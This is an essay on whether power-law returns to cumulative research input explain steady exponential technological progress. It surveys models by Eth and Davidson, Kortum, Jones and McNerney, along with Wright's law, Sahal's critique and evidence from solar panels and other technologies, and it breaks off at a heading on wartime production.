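# Do power-law returns to research explain steady exponential progress in technology?

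## The claim and the arithmetic behind it

Technologies often improve exponentially, meaning by a roughly constant percentage each year, so that their cost or performance forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale against time. The number of transistors that fit on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, which *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) converts to a steady 35% a year. Solar panel prices fell by about 11% a year over the 41 years of data in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017). The costs of many of the 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) follow the same pattern at very different speeds. Nobody has measured the rate directly for most technologies, but *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh,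 Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses patent citations to estimate it for 1,757 fields, with results ranging from 1.9% to 228.8% a year. More recently, the length of task that AI systems can complete, which the evaluation non-profit METR tracks, has also risen roughly exponentially.

The steadiness is odd because engineers have kept improving chips by about the same percentage, even though a 10% improvement to an advanced chip is a far larger absolute gain than a 10% improvement to a primitive one. Daniel Eth, who writes on the pace of AI progress, has offered an explanation that economists have long applied to whole economies.

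### Eth's argument

Eth made the argument in a social media thread, which Noosphere89 (2025) reposted on the forum LessWrong as *Exponential increase is the default (assuming it increases at all)*. A fuller version is in the appendix to Eth and Davidson (2025), *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report on what happens if AI systems take over AI research. The argument's first premise is that technology follows a power law in research input, meaning that multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. The second is that research input (researchers, money, computing power, production experience) has grown exponentially. If both are true, output grows exponentially too.

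Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work. Eth and Davidson model this by assuming that each doubling of cumulative research input, meaning all the work done so far, yields the same number of new ideas. They also assume that each idea improves the technology by some proportion, not by a fixed amount. Together, these assumptions produce the power law. Suppose each doubling of cumulative input brings 22 new ideas, and each idea raises output by 10%. Then each doubling of input multiplies output by 1.1^22, or about eight, which is three doublings of output. The returns to research, r, is the number of times output doubles for each doubling of cumulative input, so in this example r is 3.

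The argument needs both assumptions. If each idea added a fixed amount to output, each doubling of total work would also add a fixed amount (economists call this logarithmic returns), and exponential input would produce only linear improvement. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the economics paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, objects to proportional thinking on roughly these grounds. After 25 doublings, the next doubling takes chip density from 32 million to 64 million times its starting level, and the comment argues that it is unsurprising that this takes many more researchers than the first doubling did. The objection seems fair within limits. That ideas bring proportional gains is an assumption about both the technology and how progress is measured, and it could hold for some technologies but not others.

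Eth gives two reasons why the input grows in the case of AI. Some inputs, especially computing power, have been getting exponentially cheaper for reasons outside the field. Better AI also creates hype, which draws in researchers and investment. He concedes that the hype mechanism is "a bit fuzzier", since hype could just as well produce growth that is not exponential, so he relies on the observation that investment and researcher numbers do seem to have grown roughly exponentially.

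Eth and Davidson support the power law with evidence from experience curves (the fall in a product's unit cost as cumulative production rises), economy-wide growth, and efficiency gains in AI. They note that experience curves may reflect workers learning on the job more than deliberate research. They think their formulation is much more plausible than the main alternatives, but they describe most of the evidence as speculative or indirect and acknowledge that the whole relation may be "an artifact". The arithmetic provides a specific reason to take that last possibility seriously.

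### From input growth to output growth

Let A be the level of the technology and R the cumulative research input, that is, everything spent on improving it up to a given date. The power law is

A = k × R^r

where k is a constant that sets the units. Taking logarithms gives log A = log k + r × log R. Since log k never changes, any change in log A is r times the change in log R. The growth rate of a quantity is the rate at which its logarithm changes, so

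growth rate of A = r × growth rate of R.

If R grows at a steady rate g, A grows at a steady rate r × g, and A's doubling time is R's doubling time divided by r.

R is a running total, whereas statistics on research usually cover a single year: researchers employed, dollars spent. The total and the yearly flow can grow at different rates for a while. If yearly input I starts at I₀ and grows at rate g, the total after t years is

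R = R₀ + (I₀/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

where R₀ is whatever had accumulated before. Once the exponential term dwarfs the others, R is close to I/g, a fixed multiple of yearly input, and so grows at the same rate. This happens fairly soon. In a field that starts from nothing, the total is growing twice as fast as the flow when the flow has doubled once, 14% faster after three doublings and 3% faster after five.

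Economists can therefore often work with yearly research effort. Jones writes long-run growth in income per person as the growth rate of research effort times a constant that measures returns. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho show in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) that when input and output both grow exponentially, r is the growth rate of output divided by that of input. They call this the naive method. It suits rough estimates but can mislead when researchers working at the same time largely duplicate one another's efforts.

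If r = 3 and yearly input doubles every 24 months, output doubles every 8 months. If the growth rate of yearly input then halves, so that it doubles every 48 months, output will eventually double every 16 months. The slowdown takes years because the accumulated total is still growing at its old pace when the change happens. Output's doubling time is 12 months after four years and 14 months after eight. Anyone who looked for an immediate response would wrongly conclude that input made no difference.

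If yearly input stops growing, the running total R rises by the same amount every year. For a field that starts from nothing with constant input, R is proportional to t, so with r = 3 output is proportional to t^3. Output grows eightfold between year 1 and year 2, but only 33% between year 10 and year 11 and 16% between year 20 and year 21, so its curve flattens on a logarithmic scale. If a field's input had been doubling every two years before it stopped growing, output would still rise about 89-fold in the following decade, compared with about 33,000-fold if the input had kept doubling.

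Eth's explanation and an older one also differ on what happens when the research budget is frozen. The OECD, discussing Bloom and colleagues, says that if ideas do not get harder to find, a constant number of researchers should be enough for exponential improvement.

### Why a good fit proves little

The obvious way to test for a power law is to plot output against cumulative input, with both axes logarithmic, and look for a straight line. Devendra Sahal showed in 1979 why this test is weak. Suppose output grows at rate a and cumulative input at rate g, each for reasons of its own:

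A = A₀ × e^(at) and R = R₀ × e^(gt).

Solve the second equation for t, substitute the result in the first, and

A = A₀ × (R/R₀)^(a/g).

This is an exact power law with r = a/g, and the derivation doesn't require any causal link between R and A. For example, if cumulative spending on pet food grows by 5% a year and chip density grows by 35%, chip density is a power function of that spending with an exponent of about seven.

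Real data largely fit Sahal's algebra. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected costs and production for 62 technologies and found that the fitted exponent of the experience curve nearly always matched the ratio of the two time trends. Lafond and colleagues did the same for 51 products. Some of their estimates follow, with growth in logarithmic units per year (−0.121 is a fall of about 11%).

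| Product | Cost trend | Growth of cumulative production | Ratio of the two | Exponent fitted directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.498 | 0.582 | −0.86 | −0.85 |
| DRAM (memory chips) | −0.446 | 0.634 | −0.70 | −0.68 |
| Solar panels | −0.121 | 0.318 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Wind turbines | −0.038 | 0.357 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Milk | −0.020 | 0.007 | −2.9 | −2.6 |

Milk has an exponent three times that of transistors, though the database measures performance rather than cost for milk. Cumulative milk production hardly grows, so dividing even a slow rate of improvement by its growth rate gives a large exponent. It would therefore be strange to infer that dairy farmers learn three times as much from experience as chip makers.

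Forecasting contests do not distinguish between the explanations either. Nagy and colleagues used data available at past dates to predict later costs by several methods, including Wright's law, in which cost is a power of cumulative production, and a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage a year regardless of production. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Lafond and colleagues also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, although they supplied it with the actual figures for later production. Part of the reason is that a cumulative total smooths out yearly fluctuations. For magnesium, growth in yearly production varied three times as much as growth in the cumulative total. A boom or slump of a year or two therefore changes R too little to provide much of a test.

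Causation may also run from output to input. Lafond and colleagues mention that a lower price can raise demand and hence production, and Eth's own point about hype is similar in that progress attracts money. Input and output would then rise together even if the money accomplished little.

Erdil and colleagues propose that a measure of research input should, at a minimum, explain output better than the assumption that input has no effect. They report that often no available measure meets this standard. This does not show that research is useless, because if input and output both follow smooth trends, the statistics would be inconclusive whether or not research had an effect.

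Some evidence counts against Eth more directly. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work by Magee and others in which technologies kept improving exponentially even where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. They take this to suggest that long-run improvement does not depend on effort. This finding would be a serious problem for the power-law explanation if patent counts tracked research closely. Patent counts do correlate with research spending, but Erdil and colleagues point out that a change in patent law can change the count without any change in the research, so the finding is best read as a reason for caution about the power-law explanation.

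A break in the trend of input would show whether progress depends on input or on time. Nagy and colleagues give the example of a sudden acceleration in solar panel production. Under Wright's law, costs should then fall faster, while under Moore's law they should keep falling at the same rate. Their database had too few such breaks to decide between the two laws. The other way is to find cases where input varies separately from time, such as projects with the same date and methods but very different budgets.

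### Four questions for each technology

The estimate of r depends on what is counted as input and output. For chess programs, an example from Erdil and colleagues, the input could be the people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world who researches game-playing software. In a young field, the narrower count grows much faster because it starts from a lower base, and faster input growth means a lower r for the same progress. Sometimes no defensible input series exists. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light but gave up because research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it.

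Whether the relation is a power law can depend on the scale used to measure technology. Erdil and colleagues observe that it may be unclear whether to use some measure X, its logarithm or its exponential, and they suggest picking the version that ought to grow exponentially when input does. This is a reasonable modelling convention, but it partly builds in the power law. A result in dollars or transistors per chip is more convincing because people chose those units for other reasons.

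The explanation requires cumulative input to grow exponentially. If a technology's output grew exponentially while its cumulative input grew linearly, the explanation fails for that technology, even if it holds for others.

Changes in the growth of input provide a test of Eth's account. If it is right, the growth rate of output should move in the same direction, by r times the change in the growth rate of cumulative input, with a delay because input takes time to accumulate. If progress depends on time alone, the growth rate of output should not change. The most useful changes have an outside cause, such as a war, because input may also fall when slowing progress leads investors to leave a field. Noosphere89 makes a forecast of this kind for AI, predicting that the rapid growth in computing power devoted to it cannot last beyond 2030 and that progress should then be slower than in the 2020s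 unless transformative AI has arrived first.

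## Why research might follow a power law

Two unrelated trends can produce a straight line on a logarithmic plot, so the case for a power law needs a mechanism as well as a good fit to the data. Economists, physicists and others have proposed several mechanisms. These start from different pictures of research, such as a list of problems, a random search, or a machine whose parts affect one another, but most lead to nearly the same equation. They differ in what sets r and in when the relation stops holding.

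### Problems of every difficulty

In a series of essays on how to choose between fields of research, Owen Cotton-Barratt treats a field as a collection of separate problems, each with a difficulty (the work needed to solve it) and a benefit. He assumes that the difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, so that about as many problems need 100 to 1,000 days of work as need 10 to 100. He also assumes that hard problems are on average as valuable as easy ones, and that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest.

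Suppose researchers solve the easiest problems first. There are as many problems that need 100 to 1,000 days as problems that need 10 to 100, and they bring the same total benefit, but they take about ten times as much work in total. Each tenfold increase in cumulative work therefore yields the same number of solutions as the one before. Each doubling also yields a constant number, which is the "fixed number of ideas per doubling" that Eth and Davidson assume.

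In one of his numerical examples, each problem is 1.05 times as hard as the one before. Once researchers have solved a good many, each further solution adds about 5% to the total work done, so a doubling of total work brings ln 2 / ln 1.05, or about 14, more solutions. If each solution improves the technology by 2%, then 14 of them improve it by about 32%. The returns to research are

r = ln 1.02 / ln 1.05 ≈ 0.41.

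In general, r is above 1 when a typical solution improves the technology by a larger percentage than difficulty rises from one problem to the next. In Eth and Davidson's example, with 22 ideas per doubling and a 10% gain from each, each problem is about 3.2% harder than the last.

The 2% matters as much as the 1.05, because gains of a fixed size would bring only linear progress. Cotton-Barratt thinks this is roughly what happened with new drug approvals in the United States. To get an experience curve, he adds two assumptions. The first is that the effort going into learning is proportional to production. The second is that independent breakthroughs multiply, so two that would each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. He concludes that the same process may underlie both Moore's law and the rising cost of new drugs, though people usually treat them as opposites.

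Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt compares three rules for choosing among them:

- Under optimal selection, researchers know everything and take the problems with the highest ratio of benefit to cost first.
- Under difficulty-based selection, they know only the difficulties and take the easiest first.
- Under naive selection, they know nothing and work on every problem in parallel with equal resources.

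Optimal selection also gives roughly logarithmic returns, because the ratios of benefit to cost range over several orders of magnitude too. Naive selection departs from them somewhat, because work concentrates on fewer problems as researchers solve the others. When total work rises from 1,000 units to 2,000, logarithmic returns would halve the marginal benefit of work. Under naive selection, the benefit falls by a factor of only about 1.4 with 100 problems, and 1.9 with 200. He doubts that work concentrates this way much in practice, since the number of open questions in a field usually grows as people work on it. If he is right, the result depends little on how well researchers choose problems, which is reassuring because nobody has good data on that.

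The approximation is worse at the beginning and end of a field. Early returns may be higher than logarithmic and late returns lower. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted the first-rate contributors to various fields and found that their number grew as the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields but as the square root in young ones. If ideas followed the same square-root pattern and each raised output by the same percentage, output would grow faster than any power of input, and a young field with exponentially growing input would improve by a larger percentage each year. But Cotton-Barratt is unsure how well a count of contributors measures progress.

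A limited supply of problems makes it harder for the model to explain technologies that have improved enormously. A hundred solutions worth 2% each improve a technology only about sevenfold before the list runs out. For a millionfold improvement at r = 0.41, the problems' difficulties would have to span nearly fifteen orders of magnitude. The model can explain an improvement that large only if r is larger or new problems keep appearing.

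### Keeping the best of many draws

A different approach treats research as repeated random search. *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (Muth, 1986) models manufacturers as sampling from a fixed population of possible methods and keeping the cheapest one found so far. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) works through the simplest case, in which a method's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that a new method beats the current one then equals the current cost. Each success halves the cost on average, which also halves the chance of success on the next try. The expected cost after t tries is exactly 1/(1 + t), which soon approximates a power law with r = 1.

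Samuel Kortum applied this idea to the whole economy in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997). He wanted to explain why research employment in the United States rose sixfold over four decades while the patenting rate and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. In his model, each researcher occasionally has an idea whose quality is a random draw from a fixed distribution. An idea succeeds only if it beats the best so far. As the best improves, researchers need more draws to beat it, so a growing number of researchers can produce a constant flow of successes.

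The effect on output depends on how common very good ideas are. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) proves that after K independent draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. For example, after 1,000 days of temperature readings in a stable climate, the chance that tomorrow is the hottest yet is about one in 1,000. The best draw so far, Z, is therefore roughly the level that a single draw has a 1/K chance of exceeding.

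Take a Pareto distribution, in which the probability of exceeding x is x^(−β). Setting this equal to 1/K gives

Z ≈ K^(1/β),

which is a power law with r = 1/β. With β = 2, going from a thousand draws to a million raises the best from about 32 to about 1,000. In an exponential distribution, where the probability of exceeding x is e^(−x), the same increase in draws raises the best only from about 6.9 to 13.8, because Z grows as the logarithm of K. If quality is bounded and draws fall evenly between 0 and 1, the best goes from about 0.999 to 0.999999, and progress has effectively stalled.

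The table gives the results for several distributions. The last column covers a case Jones introduced, for reasons explained below, in which the number of draws grows much faster than exponentially.

| Distribution of ideas | Best of K draws grows as | Output if K grows exponentially | Output if K = 2^N and N grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | K^(1/β) | Exponential | Explosive |
| Lognormal | e^√(log K) | Slower than exponential | Faster than exponential |
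| Exponential | log K | Linear | Exponential |
| Normal (bell curve) | √(log K) | Slower than linear | Exponential, at half the growth rate of N |
| Gompertz (very thin tail) | log(log K) | Logarithm of time | Linear |
| Bounded | Approaches a ceiling | Stalls | Stalls |

Muth's costs cannot fall below zero, but they still give a power law because output per dollar is the inverse of cost. If costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability that output per dollar exceeds x is 1/x, a Pareto distribution with β = 1. If physics or materials set a minimum cost above zero, output per dollar has a ceiling and improvement eventually stops. Muth counts the prediction that improvement stops as evidence for the theory, along with its predictions of slow early gains and irregular steps, because rival theories mostly failed to match these features of manufacturing data.

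In *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, an earlier version of the model, Kortum (1994) infers from the data that ideas follow a Pareto distribution. If patents arrive at a constant rate and productivity grows by a constant percentage, the average patent must be worth a constant percentage improvement. Pareto distributions are the only fixed distributions in which ideas that beat the record beat it by the same percentage on average, however high the record is. With an exponential distribution, they beat it by the same absolute amount on average. The argument is valid, but it infers the distribution from the steady growth that the distribution is supposed to explain, so it is not independent evidence for the power law.

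Kortum's model also explains why research input might grow exponentially, which Eth has more trouble explaining. In a growing economy each successful invention applies to more goods, so the value of a patent rises as fast as the cost of finding one, and it stays worthwhile to devote a constant share of a growing population to research. But when Kortum sets the model to match the growth of research employment and productivity, it predicts more research spending than there was. When he instead uses statistical estimates of how strongly productivity responds to research, the model can match the spending, but industrial research then accounts for only 10–20% of productivity growth.

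Some of a field's progress may also come from outside its own research. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) describes applied research as a search over a given distribution, and basic research as shifting that distribution. If the amounts of both kinds of research stay constant, technology eventually improves at a steady rate set by the growth of basic knowledge. Such a field could improve for decades without any growth in its own research budget, and an analyst who credited all the progress to that budget would get r wrong.

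#### Combinations of ingredients

Jones finds the Pareto assumption slightly uncomfortable. In much of economics, such as work on city sizes and incomes, a Pareto distribution is a consequence of exponential growth, whereas Kortum has to assume one. Jones instead starts from the observation that new ideas are often combinations of old ones. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes. Most of them are useless, but their number rises so quickly that even thin-tailed distributions supply enough good ones. If the quality of recipes follows an exponential distribution, the quality of the best one grows in proportion to log(2^N), and hence to N. If researchers then increase the number of ingredients exponentially, output grows exponentially too.

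The result holds only for some distributions. With combinatorial draws, a lognormal distribution gives accelerating growth, while a Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for lifespans, gives only linear growth. Jones also replaces a strong assumption about the distribution of ideas with a strong assumption about how fast people can search. In the model, researchers can learn the value of every recipe made from the ingredients they have examined, although the number of recipes doubles with each new ingredient.

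The two models make different predictions about the flow of ideas. In Kortum's model, ideas are large and a constant flow of them sustains exponential growth, whereas in Jones's, ideas are small and the flow has to rise exponentially. Jones reports that annual numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have risen substantially, which favours his model. Kortum found flat patenting, but his data ended around 1990 and left out foreign inventors' patents in the United States. He noted that including them would give the American series a clear upward trend.

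Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that American firms' patents per unit of research input have been rising on average, while their growth after allowing for patents has declined. This fits poorly with Kortum's account of ever scarcer inventions. It seems closer to Jones's picture of many small ideas, although patents are an imperfect count of ideas. The difference between the two accounts matters less for the power law itself, because r compares research with final output and doesn't depend on whether ideas become rarer or smaller.

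### Designs with interdependent parts

Neither a list of problems nor a random search explains why some technologies improve so much faster than others. McNerney and colleagues look for the reason in engineering design. Their technology has n components, each with its own cost, and a change to any component also changes the costs of d − 1 others. Innovation proceeds by trial and error:

1. The innovator picks a component at random.
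2. The design determines which components depend on it.
3. Each component in this cluster, including the one picked, gets a new random cost.
4. The innovator keeps the change if the cluster's total cost has fallen, and otherwise discards it.

A second parameter, γ, describes how rare cheap versions of a single component are. The chance of drawing a cost below c is proportional to c^γ when c is small. For a change to succeed, all d costs in a cluster must come out low together, so the chance of beating a total cost C is proportional to C^(γd). With γ = 1 and d = 3, halving the cost makes the next success eight times less likely. Each halving therefore takes about eight times as many attempts as the last, and cost falls as the number of attempts to the power −1/3. In general, the exponent is

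r = 1/(γd).

If γd = 3, cost falls by 20% with each doubling of attempts, a common figure for experience curves. The number of components, n, affects the length of the initial slow phase but not the exponent.

In real designs, some components interact with many more parts than others. A component gets cheaper whenever someone successfully changes any cluster that contains it, so its pace depends on the smallest such cluster. The component whose smallest cluster is largest improves most slowly and comes to dominate the total cost. McNerney and colleagues call the size of that cluster the design complexity, d*, and it replaces d in the formula. If several components tie for slowest, their fluctuations average out and progress is smooth. If there is a single bottleneck, costs stay flat for long periods and then drop sharply when a change to it succeeds.

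This fits the engineer Daniel Whitney's argument that machines that carry power cannot be as modular as chips that process information. Connected parts have to match for power to pass efficiently, and waste heat and corrosion create further interactions. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) uses this argument to help explain why annual improvement rates range from 3% to 65% across technologies. But in Basnet and Magee's model, the exponential trend comes from recombining existing ideas, with science supplying new ones, and not from a power law in research effort. McNerney's account of design complexity can therefore be right even if Eth's explanation of exponential progress is wrong.

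d* is also hard to measure. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram of a car's main systems and one of its individual parts will generally give different complexities for the same car. The innovators in the model learn nothing from failed attempts. They also never redesign the product so that its parts interact less, which is one of the main things engineers do. Because d* is at least 1, the model can produce r = 3 only if γ is 1/3 or less, meaning that very cheap versions of each component are unusually plentiful. The model therefore suits the modest exponents of manufacturing better than the high returns in Eth and Davidson's example.

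### The Jones law of motion

Economists usually work with an equation that leaves the mechanism open. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies, and others have since applied it to particular technologies. With A as the level of technology and I as research input per year, it is

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × I^λ.

The constant θ sets the units. The parameter β measures how much harder improvement becomes as the technology advances, and λ measures how well research effort adds up at a given moment. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

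growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β.

For this rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. If I grows at rate g, then I^λ grows at λg, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A. Hence

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × g.

The ratio λ/β is r. The economy or technology tends towards this rate from any starting point when β is positive. If A is low relative to research effort, the fraction is large and A grows quickly until it catches up. If A is high, its growth slows until research effort catches up.

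When λ = 1, the equation produces the power law in cumulative input exactly. Multiplying both sides by A^(β−1) and adding up over time gives A^β = βθR, where R, the cumulative input, includes whatever research produced the starting level. So

A = (βθR)^(1/β), with r = 1/β.

The earlier models fit this equation. Kortum's β is the Pareto exponent. McNerney's equation for falling costs, rewritten in terms of output per dollar, is the Jones law with λ = 1 and β = γd*. In the example with problems 5% harder and gains of 2%, β is about 2.5, so after each doubling of the technology, the same percentage gain takes about 5.5 times as much research. With r = 3, it takes only 26% more. Three separate mechanisms lead to the same equation, which makes a power law more believable than any one of them does alone, though each still assumes something that produces proportional gains.

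The main alternatives to Eth's view are also special cases of the equation. Erdil and colleagues point out that if β = λ = 0, growth depends only on time and not on research effort. If β = 0 and λ = 1, the equation becomes the economist Paul Romer's well-known 1990 model, in which a constant number of researchers sustains exponential growth. Jones shows that a search model can reproduce Romer's result if ideas come from an extremely thick-tailed distribution. He regards this as an illustration of his method, because it implies that firm sizes would be far more unequal than they are.

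If λ is not 1, the level of technology depends on the timing of research input as well as its cumulative total. With λ = 0.5, for example, one researcher working for 100 years contributes ten times as much to A^β as 100 researchers working for one year, although both amount to 100 researcher-years. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind, which suggests that λ is below 1. This doesn't matter when input grows smoothly and exponentially, because output still grows λ/β times as fast as input. But a value of r estimated from such a path would overstate what a crash programme could achieve. With λ = 0.5, ten times as many researchers would at first speed up progress only about threefold.

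### Do improvements multiply?

All of these models depend on improvements being proportional to the current level of the technology, which is either assumed or follows from how ideas are distributed. It isn't obvious why improvements should be proportional. A better valve doesn't save more money in a factory that is already efficient, and if ideas get harder to find, the gains might shrink.

The usual reply is that people reuse improvements in everything they build later. If a steelmaker learns to get 1% more steel from the same inputs, it gains 1% on everything its mills produce from then on, and another 1% improvement by someone else later applies to the extra steel as well. Likewise, chip designers can reuse a more efficient circuit in later chips, where it also benefits from improved transistors. One-off savings, such as a government grant, don't compound this way, but they are a small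 part of technical progress.

This reply works well for improvements whose effects multiply. Fitting twice as many transistors into a square millimetre and halving the cost of each square millimetre cuts the cost of a transistor to a quarter, whichever engineers do first. The reply works less well when improvements reduce separate costs that are added together. If a process has two steps that cost $50 each, repeatedly halving the cost of one step can never bring the total below $50, and each halving saves less than the last. To keep reducing the total by the same proportion, engineers have to keep switching to whichever step now costs the most, and keep finding savings there.

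The best evidence against proportional improvement comes from national economies. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that total factor productivity rises by constant amounts. This is the part of economic output that capital and labour do not account for, and economists commonly use it as a measure of technology. With American productivity set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year since. That was growth of nearly 2.5% at the start, but the percentage halves once productivity has doubled. When he fits an exponential trend and a straight line to data for 1947–1983, both fit equally well, but the straight line predicts 1984–2019 much better. Across 23 countries and 129 years, the exponential model's errors in ten-year forecasts are 30% to 60% larger than the straight line's.

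A follow-up, *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026; this is Callum Jones, not Charles), reaches the same conclusion with Bayesian methods, even when starting from a low prior probability that growth is additive. It also reports that professional forecasters' predictions match the additive model.

*Is growth linear, not exponential?*, a post on the blog The Roots of Progress, accepts the evidence for linear growth in recent decades but points out that productivity has grown much faster than linearly over the centuries. Philippon handles this by letting the yearly increment jump occasionally, with breaks in the late 1600s, around 1830 and around 1930, which he links to major technologies such as electricity. As the post notes, he doesn't explain how large the jumps should be, and random breaks at a constant rate would not produce the long-run acceleration. This seems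 a serious gap in the additive model as a theory of growth, but it gives little support to the idea that gains are proportional between breaks.

Philippon's result is also an average over all industries, and individual technologies can behave differently. If chip density had risen by 35% in the first year after 1971 and by the same absolute amount each year until 2010, it would have increased about 15-fold. It actually increased several hundred thousand-fold. Growing research effort could have produced this increase from ideas that each added a fixed amount, but only if the number of ideas had grown almost as fast as density. So for chips, it cannot be true both that each doubling of research brings a fixed number of ideas and that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors.

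## Aircraft, wartime production and solar panels

The oldest evidence for a power law in technology comes from aircraft factories. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, proposed what is now Wright's law, in which the cost of building a given model of aeroplane falls as a power of the number built:

c = c₁ × Z^(−b)

Here c is the cost of a unit, c₁ is the cost of the first unit, and Z is cumulative production. Each doubling of Z multiplies cost by 2^(−b), called the progress ratio. If the progress ratio is 0.8, b is about 0.32 and the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling, is 20%. The hundredth aircraft then costs 23% as much as the first, and the thousandth costs 11%.

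According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, Wright's hypothesis was about the average labour cost of all the aircraft built so far. Most later work uses the cost of the current unit, which falls with the same exponent. If the average cost of N aircraft is proportional to N^(−b), their total cost is proportional to N^(1−b), and the last one costs 1 − b times the average. When b is 0.32, that is 68% of the average.

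Suppose cost falls by 20% each time cumulative output doubles, and cumulative output grows by 30% a year. Cumulative output then doubles every 2.6 years, and each year multiplies cost by 1.3^(−0.32), or about 0.92. Cost therefore falls by about 8% a year and halves roughly every eight years. If cumulative output grew by 10% a year, cost would fall by only 3% a year.

When technology is measured by output per dollar and the input is production experience, b equals r. A 20% learning rate therefore means an r of about 0.32, far below the 3 in Eth and Davidson's example. With an r this low, a technology improves quickly only if its production grows very fast.

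### The solar panel record

Solar panels have had that kind of growth. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) tracks the inflation-adjusted price per watt of solar panels, excluding installation, from 1975 to 2024. *Golden age* (Bush, 2026) puts the fall in price since 1975 at 99.9%, which works out at about 13% a year over 49 years. World solar capacity reached 2 terawatts in 2024, having doubled in two years. Our World in Data gives the learning rate as 20%.

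These figures don't quite fit together. At 20% per doubling, a 99.9% fall takes 31 doublings. Counting back 31 doublings from 2 terawatts gives a world capacity of about one kilowatt in 1975, which is too low because satellites already ran on solar power by then. Either prices fell by more than 20% per doubling for much of the period, or the price series overstates the fall. Lafond and colleagues fitted an exponent of −0.38, which implies 23% per doubling and would narrow the gap. The price series also joins three sources, with European benchmark prices from 2010 onward, and the joins may introduce some error.

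The solar data are consistent with a power law roughly as steep as the one Wright found for aircraft, but production grew too steadily for the data to show that the growth caused prices to fall.

### Six laws and 62 technologies

The forecasting contest by Nagy and colleagues is the broadest attempt to separate the possible explanations using peacetime data. It covered chemicals, hardware, energy technologies and some other products, with 10 to 39 years of data for each, and compared six formulas for the logarithm of cost:

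| Law | What cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore | Time |
| Wright | Cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production a year earlier |
| Goddard | Production in the current year |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and current production |
| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and time |

They tested the formulas by hindcasting. For each technology, they fitted every formula to the data up to a past year and compared its forecasts with the actual later costs, then repeated this for other past years. For the formulas based on production, they used the actual figures for later production.

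Nagy and colleagues found that errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. On a logarithmic scale, the square root of the typical error rose by about 0.025 for each additional year. They also applied Moore's law to solar data from 1977 to 2009 and expected electricity from home solar systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The expected error is thus a factor of two after 11 years and about five after 21.

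Goddard's law, which attributes all progress to economies of scale, was clearly less accurate than the others over short periods, so cumulative production contains some information that yearly production does not. Moore's law was slightly less accurate than Wright's over long periods, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

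Nordhaus's law estimates the effects of production and time together. It fitted past data well, but its forecasting errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Sahal's equivalence held for nearly all these products, so a regression could barely separate the two effects. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the forecasting errors of Wright's and Moore's laws usually have the same sign and a similar size.

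Moore's law and Wright's law also fit the working lives of spacecraft sent to other worlds almost equally well. Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021), in *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, found a typical error of 2.49 for Moore's law and 2.46 for Wright's, on a scale where 1 means a factor of two.

The 62 technologies are also a favourable sample, because products that fail in the market leave no long price record. William Nordhaus, the Yale economist behind the combined law, told *Nature* that "History is written only about the victors", in an article that Scientific American republished as *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors*.

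Even a successful technology can depart from both laws. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) traces American coal power from 1882 to 2006. The cost of building a plant fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off, although cumulative production can only increase. Pollution controls explain at least part of the rise, and a cleaner plant is in a sense a better product. But the plants' average efficiency, which had risen more than tenfold from under 3%, also stopped improving in the 1960s, at 32–34%. The price of coal fluctuated for over a century with no trend, which limits how far the cost of electricity can fall, however cheap the plants become.

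### Military production in the Second World War

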